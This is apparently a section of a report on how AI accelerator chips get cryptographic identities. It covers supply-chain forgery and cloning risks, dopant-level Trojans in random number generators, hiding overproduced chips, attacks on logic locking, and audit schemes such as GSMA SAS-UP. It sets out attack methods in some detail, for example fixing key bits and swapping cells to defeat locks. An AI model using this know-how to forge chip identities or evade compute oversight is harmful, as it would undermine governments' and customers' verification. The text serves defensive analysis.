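An accelerator can contain more than one piece of silicon, though the discussion so far has treated it as a single piece with one key. NVIDIA builds every Blackwell product from two dies, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, and joins them with a 10-terabyte-per-second link into what it calls a "unified single GPU". The package also holds stacks of memory from other companies.

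According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for checking one Blackwell GPU is the same as for the H100's generation, and the results have the same structure and content. The H100 has one main die and Blackwell has two, so a verifier probably sees a single identity for the pair, with nothing that names the second die. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish which die holds the key. If the two dies are identical, both contain the fuses and security processors, so NVIDIA could give each die a key and expose only one.

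Suppose chip 17 is a package like this, with dies A and B. The factory has put the identity key in A and certified it, and A does not check B's identity. If the packaging plant fits a different B, perhaps one that failed a test or came from an unordered wafer, A's key still works and the certificate is still valid. The plant can't make extra certified accelerators this way, because each one needs an A. The swap may be worse for a customer than for someone counting chips, because B processes half the customer's data and could have been tampered with.

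A's report might expose B if B behaves differently, but is unlikely to if B is merely a different chip. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100's report contains up to 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. Because the same values have to work for every GPU running that version, a measurement that included one die's serial number could not match them.

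On some GPUs of the H100's generation, diagnostic tests can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, which saves the owner from returning the whole GPU. NVIDIA warned that this changes the GPU's measurements, so verifiers using older drivers rejected working GPUs. NVIDIA fixed the problem in driver version r550.127.05, which accepts the repaired configuration. Attestation detected the disabled channel, but a replacement memory stack of the same type, with all its channels working, would presumably have produced the expected measurements.

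(The repair also demonstrates that some of the GPU's fuses remain writable long after it leaves the factory. It doesn't follow that the fuses with the identity key do.)

Swapping parts inside a finished package is much harder than moving a whole GPU to another board. Very dense wiring joins the dies and memory, and Gu and colleagues note that opening such a package is likely to ruin the silicon. Swapping parts is easier at the packaging plant, before they are joined. If the maker certifies the key at wafer sort, no one yet knows which die B or which memory will be packaged with die A, whereas a certificate issued at final test can at least record the combination.

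A list of serial numbers in the certificate would help the maker trace a package, but a malicious B could report another die's number. A stronger method would give B its own key. At final test, the factory could burn a hash of B's public key into A's fuses and lock them. A would then challenge B at every start and refuse to attest if the answer came from any other die. The memory would also need keys, which would require its makers' cooperation.

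NVIDIA already uses separate identities on a larger scale in the GB200 switch system. It gives separate keys to the root-of-trust chips for the management controller, the network switches and other parts, and the management controller collects their signed reports. If a technician replaces one of these chips with a genuine spare, the spare has its own valid certificate, so the verifier will detect the change only if it has a record of which parts belonged together. That flexibility is useful on a tray, where parts fail and need replacing. Nobody expects to replace a die inside a package, so permanently tying B's key to A would have little downside for the owner.

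## Who in the supply chain could copy or forge an identity

Creating a false identity often requires two things, such as Caliptra's authentication key and a way to send requests to the HSM, so it matters which company holds each. A technician who can reach the HSM, for example, may not have the key. The table below lists the parties roughly in the order in which they handle chip 17. It assumes a fairly careful design, close to Caliptra 2.0, in which each chip makes its own seed at final test and the HSM there signs only requests with a valid tag.

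| Party | What it holds | Cloning | Forgery | Substitution | Overproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Design files, class keys, often the CA's root key | By weakening the design | Yes, if it runs the CA | No | No, by definition |
| Foundry | Masks, class keys, blank wafers | By sabotaging the circuit | Needs access to the HSM | No | Yes, but needs help to get certificates |
| Wafer-sort house | Blank dies, first test tokens, fuse access | No, unless the secrets exist by then | Only if the CA signs from its lists | By swapping identifiers | By reporting good dies as bad |
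| Packaging and final-test house | Finished chips, later tokens, connection to the HSM | If it can read or inject the seed | Needs the authentication key | Yes, before it joins the dies | By reporting good chips as bad |
| HSM or CA operator | Signing access, authentication key | Only if it supplies the secrets | Yes | No | By certifying chips that others have hidden |
| Board maker | Certified chips | Only by extraction | No | Yes | No |
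| Handler of returns and scrap | Returned and rejected chips | Only by extraction | No | Yes | By repairing rejects |

The foundry knows the authentication key, because the key is part of the circuit it prints. It still can't forge an identity alone, because it would also need the HSM, which is in somebody else's building. The CA operator can forge one without help. It can also certify a genuine chip as the wrong model, which none of the columns cover. Chipmakers often sell the same die in a faster and a slower version. If an export licence covers only the slower one, a false entry in the certificate could make a restricted accelerator look like a permitted one.

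A designer can order 60,000 chips and tell a regulator about only 50,000. This isn't overproduction, which means making more chips than the designer ordered, but it also leaves the regulator unaware of some of the chips.

Whoever handles returned chips can take them to a laboratory without anyone missing them, because their owners have written them off. If a chip then goes back into service, its owner may be relying on a secret that the handler has read. CHIPS Alliance concedes that the randomness an owner can add to a Caliptra chip doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who reads the fuses during a return also reads the added randomness.

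One company may fill several rows. In a conference keynote, Best (2024), an engineer at the chip-security firm Rambus, treated the foundry and wafer sort as one stage. His keynote was about authentication chips, the small chips that prove a printer cartridge or similar product is genuine. In his scheme, wafer sort checks a key built into the circuit and adds a sort key. Final test checks the sort key and adds another key, which the maker of the finished product checks before adding a signed certificate. A wafer stolen before sorting would fail at final test because its dies have no sort key. The scheme protects much less against a foundry that does its own sorting, because a thief there would also have the sort keys.

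### When the foundry helps the test house

OpenTitan's designers assume that the foundry does not help the OSAT defeat the provisioning appliance's check that a chip is genuine. If it did, a technician at the OSAT could try to get a certificate for a key pair made on a laptop. The technician would need the key that genuine chips use to tag their requests. If that key is built into the circuit, the foundry can read it from the design and pass it on. The appliance may also compare the device identifier in the request with a list from wafer test, but if the foundry ran that test, it can add extra identifiers to the list.

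The technician now computes a correct tag and sends the message over the tester's usual connection. The appliance signs the certificate and reports it to the manufacturer's device register, which then lists the laptop as a chip. If the factory doesn't collect identifiers, a step OpenTitan makes optional, the foundry can do this without altering a list.

OpenTitan keeps the details of this check secret and mentions some mitigations, so the attack may be harder than described here. It could be easier in the flow with injected secrets, where the tester has the appliance verify the tag and stops if the check fails. A dishonest tester could ignore the failure and request the secrets and certificate anyway. Unless the appliance itself rejects that request, the OSAT could carry out the attack without the foundry.

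The Intel patent by Gotze and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a chip proves it is genuine only by holding a class key. Anyone with that key could invent an identifier, a PUF key and a report of fuse settings that describes a production chip. These would pass all the checks listed in the patent, and the server would send back a production key encrypted under the invented PUF key. The inventors were trying to keep production keys out of prototypes, which is easier than keeping them from the company that prints the class key.

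*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a way to compare groups that could collude. A threat gets a score of 10 when every relevant party takes part, and a lower score, set by judgement, when parties are removed. For example, a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change hidden in a circuit, scores 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines circuit blocks from different suppliers, all take part. The score is 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the groups and don't measure how much worse one is than another.

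Rekhi and colleagues cover Trojans and stolen designs, but not identity keys. Applying their method to a Caliptra-like factory gives a different pattern:

| Who takes part | Certificates for keys on a laptop | Certificates for surplus chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | No | No |
| Final-test house | No | Yes, for chips it reports as failed, while the HSM has signatures to spare |
| Foundry and final-test house | Yes, up to the HSM's quota | Yes, and they can make their counts agree |
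| CA operator | Yes | Yes, if somebody supplies the chips |
| CA operator and foundry | Yes | Yes |

The score for Trojans rises with each party that joins the group, because more parties can insert more of them. The score for forged certificates depends on whether the group can obtain a signature. The foundry's help determines whether a final-test house can forge certificates, but adds almost nothing to what a CA operator can do.

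Assuming that the foundry and the OSAT won't collude offers little protection if one company does both jobs. TSMC makes wafers for NVIDIA and also does the CoWoS packaging that joins the dies to their memory. If it also did the final test of the same chips, it would have both the authentication key and access to the HSM. A government could get both from separate firms in its territory by ordering the foundry to hand over the design and the OSAT to let in someone it sends. Neither firm would need to know about the other's order, and separate audits of the two sites might find nothing wrong.

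A maker can reduce this risk by doing final test in a different country from the foundry, or by having a central facility sign, but neither would stop a foundry that learns the chips' own secrets.

### Keys that the foundry can predict

If a chip makes its own seed, nobody in the factory has to handle it. A foundry could still learn the seed by building a random number generator whose output only looks random. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how a foundry might do this without adding transistors or wires.

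A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, traces of other elements that the foundry adds to the silicon. The foundry can make a storage cell always output the same bit by swapping one type of dopant for the other in part of the cell. This does not change the wiring or the outlines of the transistors.

The team applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator keeps two secret 128-bit numbers, a key *K* and a counter *c*, and produces each output by encrypting one with the other:

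*r* = AES(*K*, *c*)

*K* and *c* normally come from a physical source of noise. The Trojan fixes all 128 bits of *K* and 96 bits of *c*, which leaves only 32 bits that vary. An output can then take only about 4.3 billion values, and the saboteur can list them all. The outputs look random to anyone else because AES is a good cipher, and they passed NIST's statistical tests.

The longer journal version, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), explains how the Trojan also gets past the generator's self-test. At each power-up, the generator runs on a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Fixed bits would normally give the wrong checksum, but the saboteur can choose their values, and the team estimates that about two billion tries in simulation would find a set that gives the right one. The modification affects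 4 of the 32 transistors in each of 224 cells, or 896 transistors.

Becker and colleagues showed this with layouts and simulations but did not manufacture a sabotaged chip. They thought the hardest part in practice would probably be learning the design and its test procedure. Caliptra's circuit code is public, so a foundry would have less to work out.

The attack would need changes to work on a Caliptra seed. When the Intel generator isn't busy, it takes in fresh noise after every 128-bit output. A 512-bit seed would use four outputs with 32 unknown bits each, for a total of 128, which is far too many to search. A foundry might do better to fix bits in the register that holds the finished device secret. If it left 40 bits free, 10,000 processor cores each testing 1,000 keys a second could try every possible secret in about 30 hours. The fixed bits would be the same in every chip of that design,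 so a single search would expose the whole product line. No software can read the device secret, so ordinary tests wouldn't detect that most of its bits are fixed.

A maker could check for this cheaply by burning a known seed into a few chips it doesn't intend to sell. The designer can calculate which public key each chip should produce, and a register with stuck bits would almost certainly produce a different one. This test bypasses the generator, so it can't show whether the generator is sound. Mixing in randomness from an HSM addresses that risk, because the foundry would also have to guess the HSM's number. With both measures in place, a saboteur would need something more sophisticated than stuck bits, such as a circuit that recognises the test.

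### Can inspection find a sabotaged chip?

Dopant changes can be seen under an electron microscope, although Becker and colleagues expected them to be almost invisible. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues examined a purpose-built chip that uses the same principle to resist reverse engineering. They stripped it down to the contacts just above the transistors and could tell the dopant types apart. This took up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer.

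Later work looked at a simpler kind of sabotage, in which someone replaces one standard cell with another. Standard cells are the ready-made gates designers use to build a chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers compared images of four chips with design files in which a colleague had secretly changed 40 details. They found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

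Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better algorithm and missed none of the changes. But they also asked which swaps a well-informed saboteur would choose, and found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but look identical by their measure, usually because one gives the opposite output of the other. They found one such pair at 40 nanometres, one at 90 and none at 65. The 40-nanometre pair is a cell that always outputs one and a cell that always outputs zero. Designers may well build class keys from such cells, so the resemblance could also hinder a laboratory trying to read a class key from this kind of image.

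Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small processor core that OpenTitan also uses, with the 28-nanometre cells to see how much damage a few swaps could do. Swapping two cells made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did this, too, in design files and simulation. They recommend that designers avoid the look-alike pairs, which can be done with little overhead. They also say that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can make any change it likes.

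Detection has therefore improved against dopant changes and careless swaps, but much less against careful swaps. It was clearly worst for the cell library with the smallest features, though four libraries are too few to establish a trend. Accelerators have features far smaller than 28 nanometres, and nobody has published the same test on them.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so a maker can check only a sample. If a foundry used altered masks for one wafer in ten, a maker who took apart five chips from random wafers would get five unaltered ones 59% of the time.

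These results raise a doubt about NIST's ranking. Rekhi and colleagues consider a manufacturer a weaker source of Trojans than a designer, partly because they assume it has to add hardware, which makes the Trojan easier to detect. The dopant changes and cell swaps add no hardware.

According to Becker's 2013 slides, no one had yet found a genuine hardware Trojan, and there seems to have been no public case since then of one in an accelerator's identity circuits. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people are able to look for one.

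### 1,800 chips that nobody recorded

Suppose a designer orders 1,000 wafers with 60 accelerator dies each. The foundry reports a yield of 70%.

| | Yield | Good dies out of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the foundry reports | 70% | 42,000 |
| What it actually made | 73% | 43,800 |
| Dies it can keep | | 1,800 |

The designer would have trouble noticing a lie about yield, because yield varies from wafer to wafer and improves as a process matures, and much of what the designer knows about it comes from the foundry. Running extra wafers would leave more traces, since the foundry would need about 41 of them to get 1,800 good dies, plus the materials and machine time to make them.

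Counting all the dies, including the bad ones, is a more reliable check. If a foundry claims 18,000 rejects but has only 16,200, it will be 1,800 short when the designer demands all of them back. The foundry could fill the gap with rejects from another production run, but that run would have to be unrecorded.

Whether the 1,800 chips can get certificates depends on the final-test house and on what the HSM counts. The chips are genuine, and under Caliptra they hold the real authentication key, so their certificate requests carry valid tags. An HSM with no signing limit will sign certificates for all 1,800 if somebody puts them on the tester.

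If the maker allows 42,000 signatures and 2% of the delivered dies are lost in packaging, 840 signatures are left over. The final-test house can use them for 840 of the hidden chips, leaving the other 960 without signatures. A list of identifiers from wafer sort helps only if it leaves out the dies that the foundry called bad. Even then, the foundry could burn the identifiers of the 840 lost dies into 840 hidden dies, provided it has waited to program the hidden ones. The maker can close this gap by cancelling a die's identifier and unused signature as soon as the die fails, if the packaging house reports failures truthfully.

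An accelerator without a certificate can still run computations unless its firmware requires one. A cloud customer who checks attestation won't accept it, but a buyer who wants to stay off a government's register may prefer it, since a chip that has never had a certificate isn't on any list. Such a buyer doesn't need the false identities in the table above.

Secret accelerators also need memory and packaging, however. If each package takes six stacks of memory, 1,800 packages need 10,800 stacks, which come from a handful of suppliers. They also need time on packaging lines that paying customers are competing for. These requirements probably hinder overproduction more than anything in the die itself, and an investigator could check a maker's numbers against memory deliveries.

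Rejects are a second source of extra chips. Best ranks theft as the easiest attack on a supply chain and the recovery of discarded chips as the next easiest. He calculates that a batch of 25 wafers holds 700,000 authentication chips, enough for $140 million of products at $200 each. In the example above, the same batch would hold 1,500 accelerator dies, which are much easier to track. But an accelerator contains many copies of the same core, and a die with a few faulty cores can still be useful if they are switched off. If that were true of 5% of the 16,200 real rejects, a scrap dealer could recover 810 working chips.

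Best points out that a verifier can't determine from a chip alone whether it was stolen or rebuilt. The verifier also needs a record of the chip's history, which Best considers difficult to keep at large commercial scale. This should be easier for accelerators, because it is practical for their makers to watch a die being crushed.

Fake chips in general are better documented. In 2010 the US authorities charged a broker called VisionTech with selling counterfeits. According to Becker and colleagues, many were destined for high-speed train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control systems. That case involved false labels, not copied keys. No overproduced accelerator with a genuine certificate appears to have been publicly reported, though a successful case would look like normal business.

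### Locking the chips until the designer releases them

Researchers have proposed several ways to make surplus chips useless to the foundry. The simplest is activation, in which each chip leaves the foundry locked and outputs its own random number, perhaps from a PUF. The designer computes an unlocking code for that number and sends it back. The 1,800 hidden chips stay locked because the designer never receives their numbers.

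This works against a foundry that makes extra chips from unaltered masks, but it works badly against one that changes the masks. The lock relies on a final circuit that checks the code, and the Ibex experiment suggests that swapping a couple of cells could make such a circuit accept any code. A foundry could also use stuck bits to give several chips the same "random" number, so that one code unlocks them all. The designer might notice repeated numbers among the chips it activates, but the foundry would only need each extra chip to match one that the designer has already activated.

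Split testing is a defense against false yield reports. The chip scrambles its test results, so the tester can't tell which dies passed. The designer decodes the results and unlocks the good dies. A foundry that sets aside 1,800 dies at random would then get only about 1,314 working ones, all still locked. But the designer has to process results for every die, and the foundry loses the data it normally uses to improve its process. The tester may also be able to identify a dead die because it draws too much current or none, and the foundry could use the masks to work out the scrambling. The same swapped cells that defeat an activation lock would also defeat split testing.

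Logic locking builds the lock into the calculation itself. The designer adds extra gates that give wrong results unless the chip holds the right key. Take a circuit that should output *A* AND *B*, and lock it with two key bits:

output = (*A* XOR *K*₁) AND (*B* XOR *K*₂)

The right key is 00. An attacker who has the locked design and one working chip sets both of the chip's inputs to 1, and the chip returns 1. For the same inputs, the locked design gives 1 under key 00 but 0 under 01, 10 and 11, so this one test eliminates all the wrong keys.

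Real circuits have far more key bits, but a program can do the same thing systematically. It finds an input for which two remaining keys would produce different outputs, tries it on the working chip, and discards every key that gives the wrong output. Rekhi and colleagues call this the Boolean satisfiability attack. It works best when the attacker can use the chip's internal test circuits, which a production accelerator should have switched off. Rekhi and colleagues also cite other methods that need only the normal inputs and outputs.

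To find the key, a foundry can study the locked design alongside a working chip, which anyone can buy. Before working chips exist, it can compare the design with the many others it has manufactured. The circuit determines the key, so every chip has the same one, and a foundry that finds it once can unlock all 1,800. The party that loads the key at final test doesn't need an attack because it already has the key.

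Counting dies and limiting signatures seem more useful to an accelerator maker than any of these locks, because they don't depend on the foundry printing the lock correctly. Activation could still help against theft in transit. It also stops a locked chip from computing at all, which withholding a certificate doesn't do.

### A vendor that forges, or a government that makes it

A vendor with its own certificate authority can forge identities more easily than any of its suppliers. Its staff need only sign a public key generated on a laptop, and the certificate would pass every check because the vendor issued it. CHIPS Alliance observes that vendors have reasons to protect the system, because they rely on it for handling returns and for confidential computing. Those reasons are commercial, and a government may not care about them.

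Governments have used secret ownership and court orders to try to get around the security of commercial products. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had arranged for many of the foreign governments that bought its machines to get ones with weakened encryption. Some customers used the company's machines for decades. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by creating special software, which the phone would run only if Apple signed it. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign software. No public evidence shows a government forcing an accelerator maker to certify a false key.

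A single forged key would be enough for spying. A customer of a confidential cloud service sends data only to a GPU that has passed attestation. If an intelligence agency runs a program that holds a certified key, the customer's software will accept the program as a genuine GPU and send the data to the agency.

Deceiving inspectors takes more keys. Suppose a country wants to declare 10,000 accelerators at one site but keep 2,000 of them elsewhere. With 2,000 forged identities, it could register laptops in their place from the start and leave the real chips undeclared. It would be even easier to have its own vendor build 2,000 chips without certificates, because an inspector who counts certificates would miss them. An inspector from another country therefore can't take the vendor's signature as evidence that the declaration is complete, and has some reason to doubt each entry on it.

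Requiring a second certificate authority (CA) in another country to sign every key would make secret forgery harder, but only if that CA watched the chips being tested. Signing a list supplied by the vendor would add no protection. A public log of all certificates would also help. It wouldn't show which certificates belong to laptops rather than accelerators, but anyone could compare the total with estimates of how many wafers and memory stacks the vendor had bought. That comparison might expose several thousand forged keys, but a few made for spying would fall within the estimates' margin of error.

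## What accreditation of a personalization site checks

Someone has to visit a factory and examine its machines, records and staff to check whether it kept copies of its chips' secrets or certified more keys than the number of chips it shipped. Auditors have done this for phone companies since at least 2003, because a factory that makes SIM cards can also clone them.

### Auditing a SIM factory

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, runs the Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production (SAS-UP). A UICC is commonly called a SIM and can be a removable card or an embedded chip (an eSIM). In April 2024 the GSMA's public list, *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)*, had 67 accredited sites, in countries from Germany to Nigeria. Accreditation usually lasts about two years. For example, Siliconware, a Taiwanese outsourced chip assembly and test company, had a site certificate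 that ran to October 2024 and now has one that runs to the end of October 2026.

Specialist companies carry out the audits. According to the scheme's methodology, GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), they typically make a single visit of several days to read documents, interview staff and test some of the controls. Two firms, FML and ChaseWaterford, signed the SAS-UP certificates that the GSMA posted in 2024 and early 2025. The GSMA also runs a related scheme for the servers that manage eSIMs. A recent certificate from that scheme, GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Valid* (2026), lists the auditing firms as SRC and NCC Group, which also reviewed Caliptra's firmware. A site renewing its accreditation must meet the same requirements as a new one, according to GSMA's *First Certified Date on SAS Certified Sites List* (2024).

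The newest SAS-UP certificates refer to version 9.3 of the standard. Version 9.2, published as GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2024), lists seven direct threats to a site, and three of them are ways to make a duplicate. A technical fault can produce one, as can a card that somebody should have destroyed after rework, or data that somebody uses twice. The other four are theft or loss, disclosure of secrets, unauthorized changes to data, and mix-ups between materials. Most of what the standard expects would carry over to an accelerator plant:

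| Area | What the standard expects | What it could hinder at an accelerator site |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | The highest class of protection for private and secret keys | Theft of the CA's signing key |
| Staff | Records that identify who worked on each batch | A technician swapping signing requests unnoticed |
| Logistics | Rejected chips stay traceable until the site destroys them | Sale of working chips that the site reported as failed |
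| Production data | Control over reuse, and separation between customers | Cloning |
| Networks | Protected transfers inside the site and between sites | Extra entries in a list of keys to certify |

The standard covers a SIM only after others have designed, manufactured, assembled and tested the blank chip. The excluded design stage includes setting up the "delivery keys" that protect data later loaded into the chip. An accelerator scheme with the same boundary would not check how some of the most important secrets were handled during design. Caliptra's authentication key, for example, is part of the circuit, so auditors would check how the test floor's HSM stores its copy but not who had seen the key in the design files.

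### One chip, several sites

A site's certificate may cover only some of the steps in personalizing a chip. GSMA's *SAS-UP Scope Definitions* (2023) lists separate accreditations for generating the data, personalizing the chips, managing certificates and packaging the result. The work on one chip often takes place in several buildings. Infineon's chip factory in Dresden, for instance, writes data into chips while they are still on the wafer but doesn't generate that data. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Infineon Technologies Dresden GmbH* (2025) assigns the management of customers' keys to Munich and the computer systems to two sites in Austria.

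Samsung's accredited site at Yongin in South Korea receives data from a customer, passes it to a subcontractor that personalizes the wafers, and stores the finished wafers. None of this is among the four activities, but the auditors still wanted the site in the scheme because its systems control what happens to a die's data when the die fails. If die 40 fails, for example, the factory may reassign its data to die 41, which creates a clone if die 40 still works. GSMA warns in *SAS UP Certificate Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd* (2025) that a failure of these controls "could result in duplicate production".

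GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd* (2024) puts key handling outside the scope of Siliconware's audit. Qualcomm generates the secret data in San Diego and sends it to its own computers inside Siliconware's plant in Taichung. Siliconware's tester then runs Qualcomm's test program, and the data stays encrypted until the chip loads it. According to the certificate, Siliconware treats the encryption as a black box and can't decrypt the data.

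This keeps the secrets from Siliconware, but someone who sees only that Siliconware is accredited could easily assume the auditors had checked the keys. The GSMA deals with this by making Siliconware's certificate depend on Qualcomm's accreditation in San Diego. The certificate for ASE's plant in Kaohsiung similarly depended on NXP's in Hamburg. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate ASE Inc. Kaohsiung Taiwan* (2024) gave March 2026 as the expiry date.

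A buyer of accelerators would need the same chain of audits. If NVIDIA or AMD put its own HSM in a contractor's plant, an audit of the contractor would show very little about the HSM, so someone would also have to audit the company that controls it.

### Why eSIM makers take part

SAS-UP is officially voluntary. For a company that makes eSIM chips, however, staying out would mean making chips that most phone companies' servers reject.

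An eSIM leaves the factory without a phone company's account on it. When a customer signs up, a server sends the chip a profile, which contains the account details and a secret key that the phone network recognises. Before sending it, the server checks the chip's device certificate, because a fake chip could copy the key. The eSIM's manufacturer signed that certificate with its CA key, which the GSMA's certificate issuer certified. Without the issuer's certificate, the server can't trace the manufacturer's device certificates to a root it trusts.

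The GSMA's *SGP.24 v2.6.1* (2025) makes compliance with the GSMA's eSIM rules "an eligibility pre-requisite" for issuing a manufacturer's certificate. The Samsung certificate requires Samsung to keep the Yongin site accredited if chips that pass through it are to belong to the GSMA's certificate system. If a plant loses its accreditation, its customers can lose access to the market, so they have a reason to care how the plant handles rejected dies.

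In other respects the SIM industry is less strict than Caliptra's designers. The SAS-UP standard treats generating an eSIM's key pair as part of preparing the production data, before personalization. The factory therefore injects the private key, and auditors must check that the copies outside the chip stay secret. If each chip generated its own key pair, the auditors would have fewer places to check.

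### Site certificates under Common Criteria

SAS-UP covers one kind of product, while Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, can cover almost any. A company states what its product is supposed to protect and against whom, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Smart-card chips commonly go through this process.

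Part of the evaluation covers how the company develops, makes and delivers the product. These requirements have names beginning with ALC, for life cycle. ALC_DVS covers the security of the sites where people work on the product, ALC_CMC and ALC_CMS cover control over its versions and parts, and ALC_DEL covers delivery. A laboratory that evaluates a smart-card chip may therefore have to visit the factory as well as attack the chip.

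Common Criteria's *Site Certification* lets a factory apply for its own certificate, so laboratories evaluating different products made there can avoid repeating the same inspection. The factory writes a site security target, which describes the site, the threats to it and the life-cycle support (ALC) requirements it claims to meet. Evaluators of later products can reuse the result, but they still have to check that it covers what their product needs. For example, a certificate that covers only wafer storage isn't enough if the site also writes the product's secrets into the chip.

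ALC_DVS originally left a lot to the evaluator's judgement because it describes what to examine but sets no minimum. One laboratory could therefore accept a lock that another would reject. European certification bodies agreed on a common minimum, which they published as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes a version, also titled *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), for EUCC, the European scheme that has replaced the separate national ones. ENISA last updated this version in December 2025. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), a draft of the scheme, already included an annex of about 40 pages on site requirements.

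Common Criteria has one advantage over SAS-UP, which is that its scope would not have to change to cover accelerators. But a company can choose which claims to have evaluated, and there is no equivalent of the GSMA's issuer to refuse a certificate to an accelerator maker that has no claims evaluated.

### The Kigen key extraction

A 2025 case shows that a well-run site can still produce chips with weak identities. Kigen makes the software that runs on eSIM chips, and the GSMA's list of April 2024 included its sites in Dublin and in Noida, India. Researchers at Security Explorations, a Polish security firm, extracted the private identity key from a chip running Kigen's software. They sent Kigen proof on 17 March 2025, and Kigen confirmed it three days later, according to Security Affairs' *Experts uncover critical flaws in Kigen eSIM technology affecting billions*.

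Security Explorations got in through the generic test profile that the GSMA publishes so phone makers can try out an eSIM without opening an account with a phone company. The keys for managing that profile were publicly known. An attacker who had the chip in hand and could switch it to the test profile could therefore install a small program on it, according to a Kigen statement quoted in The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025). The chip's Java Card software should have confined that program, but it failed to, and Security Explorations' program reached the identity key.

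The researchers then used the key outside the chip. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* reports that they downloaded decrypted profiles from AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and several other phone companies. The companies' servers checked the certificate and accepted it because it was genuine. The researchers point out that a thief with such a key doesn't need to break into a tamper-resistant chip to get a phone company's secrets, since the server will send them to his computer.

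All of this can happen without a mistake in Dublin or Noida, because a site can count every chip, destroy every reject and guard its keys perfectly while loading software that later exposes the keys. In September 2024, before the Kigen case, the GSMA told Security Explorations that SAS certifies the security of production sites. It said that a site's duty to report covers incidents at the site, so a flaw in the product wouldn't necessarily count.

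The GSMA certifies eSIM products separately, and its *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025) analyses the list of certified products rather than the list of sites. One part of this certification, eUICC Security Assurance, evaluates the security of the chip and its software. It is unclear whether the version that the researchers broke had passed this evaluation. The GSMA confirmed to Security Explorations that manufacturers must complete the compliance process before they can request a certificate, but said it couldn't answer questions about specific products. IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026) reports Kigen's March 2026 announcement that its eSIM products had achieved eUICC Security Assurance certification.

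The GSMA responded with version 7 of its test profile specification, dated 18 June 2025, which replaced all earlier versions. Test profiles must now either block the remote loading of programs or use random keys that the testers keep confidential. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) adds that Kigen's software no longer lets anyone install a program on any test profile. In *Kigen eUICC issue (custom backdoor vs. FW update bug)* (2025), the researchers at Security Explorations said that they had reported another possible flaw in July and that Kigen had refused to give them the patches to check.

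Product evaluation and site accreditation catch mostly different problems. A laboratory that attacks samples of an accelerator might find a forgotten test feature, but it can't tell whether a technician copied the seeds of the chips that went to customers. An auditor on the test floor might catch the technician but is unlikely to find a flaw in the firmware. Both can detect a few mistakes. For example, if a plant ships Caliptra chips that are still in their manufacturing state, a laboratory could notice from a sample and an auditor from the production records.

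### Has anyone accredited an accelerator site?

No site appears to be accredited for giving AI accelerators their identities. SAS-UP currently covers only SIMs. A Common Criteria site certificate could cover this work, but no accelerator maker seems to have announced one that does.

Several companies on the GSMA's list, including ASE, Siliconware and Amkor, also package and test many other kinds of chip, but their accreditation doesn't cover all of that work. ASE's covers Building K7 in an export zone in Kaohsiung, with data centres in Buildings K11 and K24. An accelerator line in another building might share K7's guards and management practices, but SAS auditors would not have examined its HSM.

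The closest precedent is the integrated eSIM, a block inside a larger chip such as a phone's main processor. The GSMA added integrated eSIMs to SAS-UP in 2019. Personalizing one can take two steps, one to give the hardware its security credentials and another to add the SIM's software and data. Siliconware does the hardware step for Qualcomm, so the chips are presumably processors with a SIM block inside. If so, GSMA auditors have already examined a plant where a tester loads credentials into a large processor, which is very close to injecting a seed at an accelerator plant.

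Caliptra's specification leaves testing, initialization and certification after manufacture to the companies that make the chip. An accelerator maker could therefore advertise an open, carefully reviewed root of trust even if no outsider has ever visited the floor where its chips get their certificates.

### Should accelerator plants have audits too?

The best reason to extend these schemes is that some claims cannot be checked any other way. For example, NVIDIA says it destroys all copies of the H100's private keys, and auditors could check this by looking for copies in the HSM's settings, the tester's logs and the nightly backups.

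A new scheme for accelerators could reuse much of the *SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023), which the GSMA wrote for several schemes to share. The document already covers key management, staff, logistics and two-step personalization. The new scheme would mostly need to add what SAS-UP leaves out, such as class keys in the design files and the return of chips for repair.

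Cost is a weak objection for products this expensive. If audits and the controls they require cost a site $2 million over two years, and the site personalizes 200,000 accelerators in that time, they would add $10 to the cost of a product that sells for thousands of dollars. SIM makers accept such audits for a far cheaper product. Few sites would need auditing. According to I-Connect007, an industry database lists more than 820 assembly and test facilities worldwide in 2026, but audits would be needed only at those that give accelerators their secrets or certificates.

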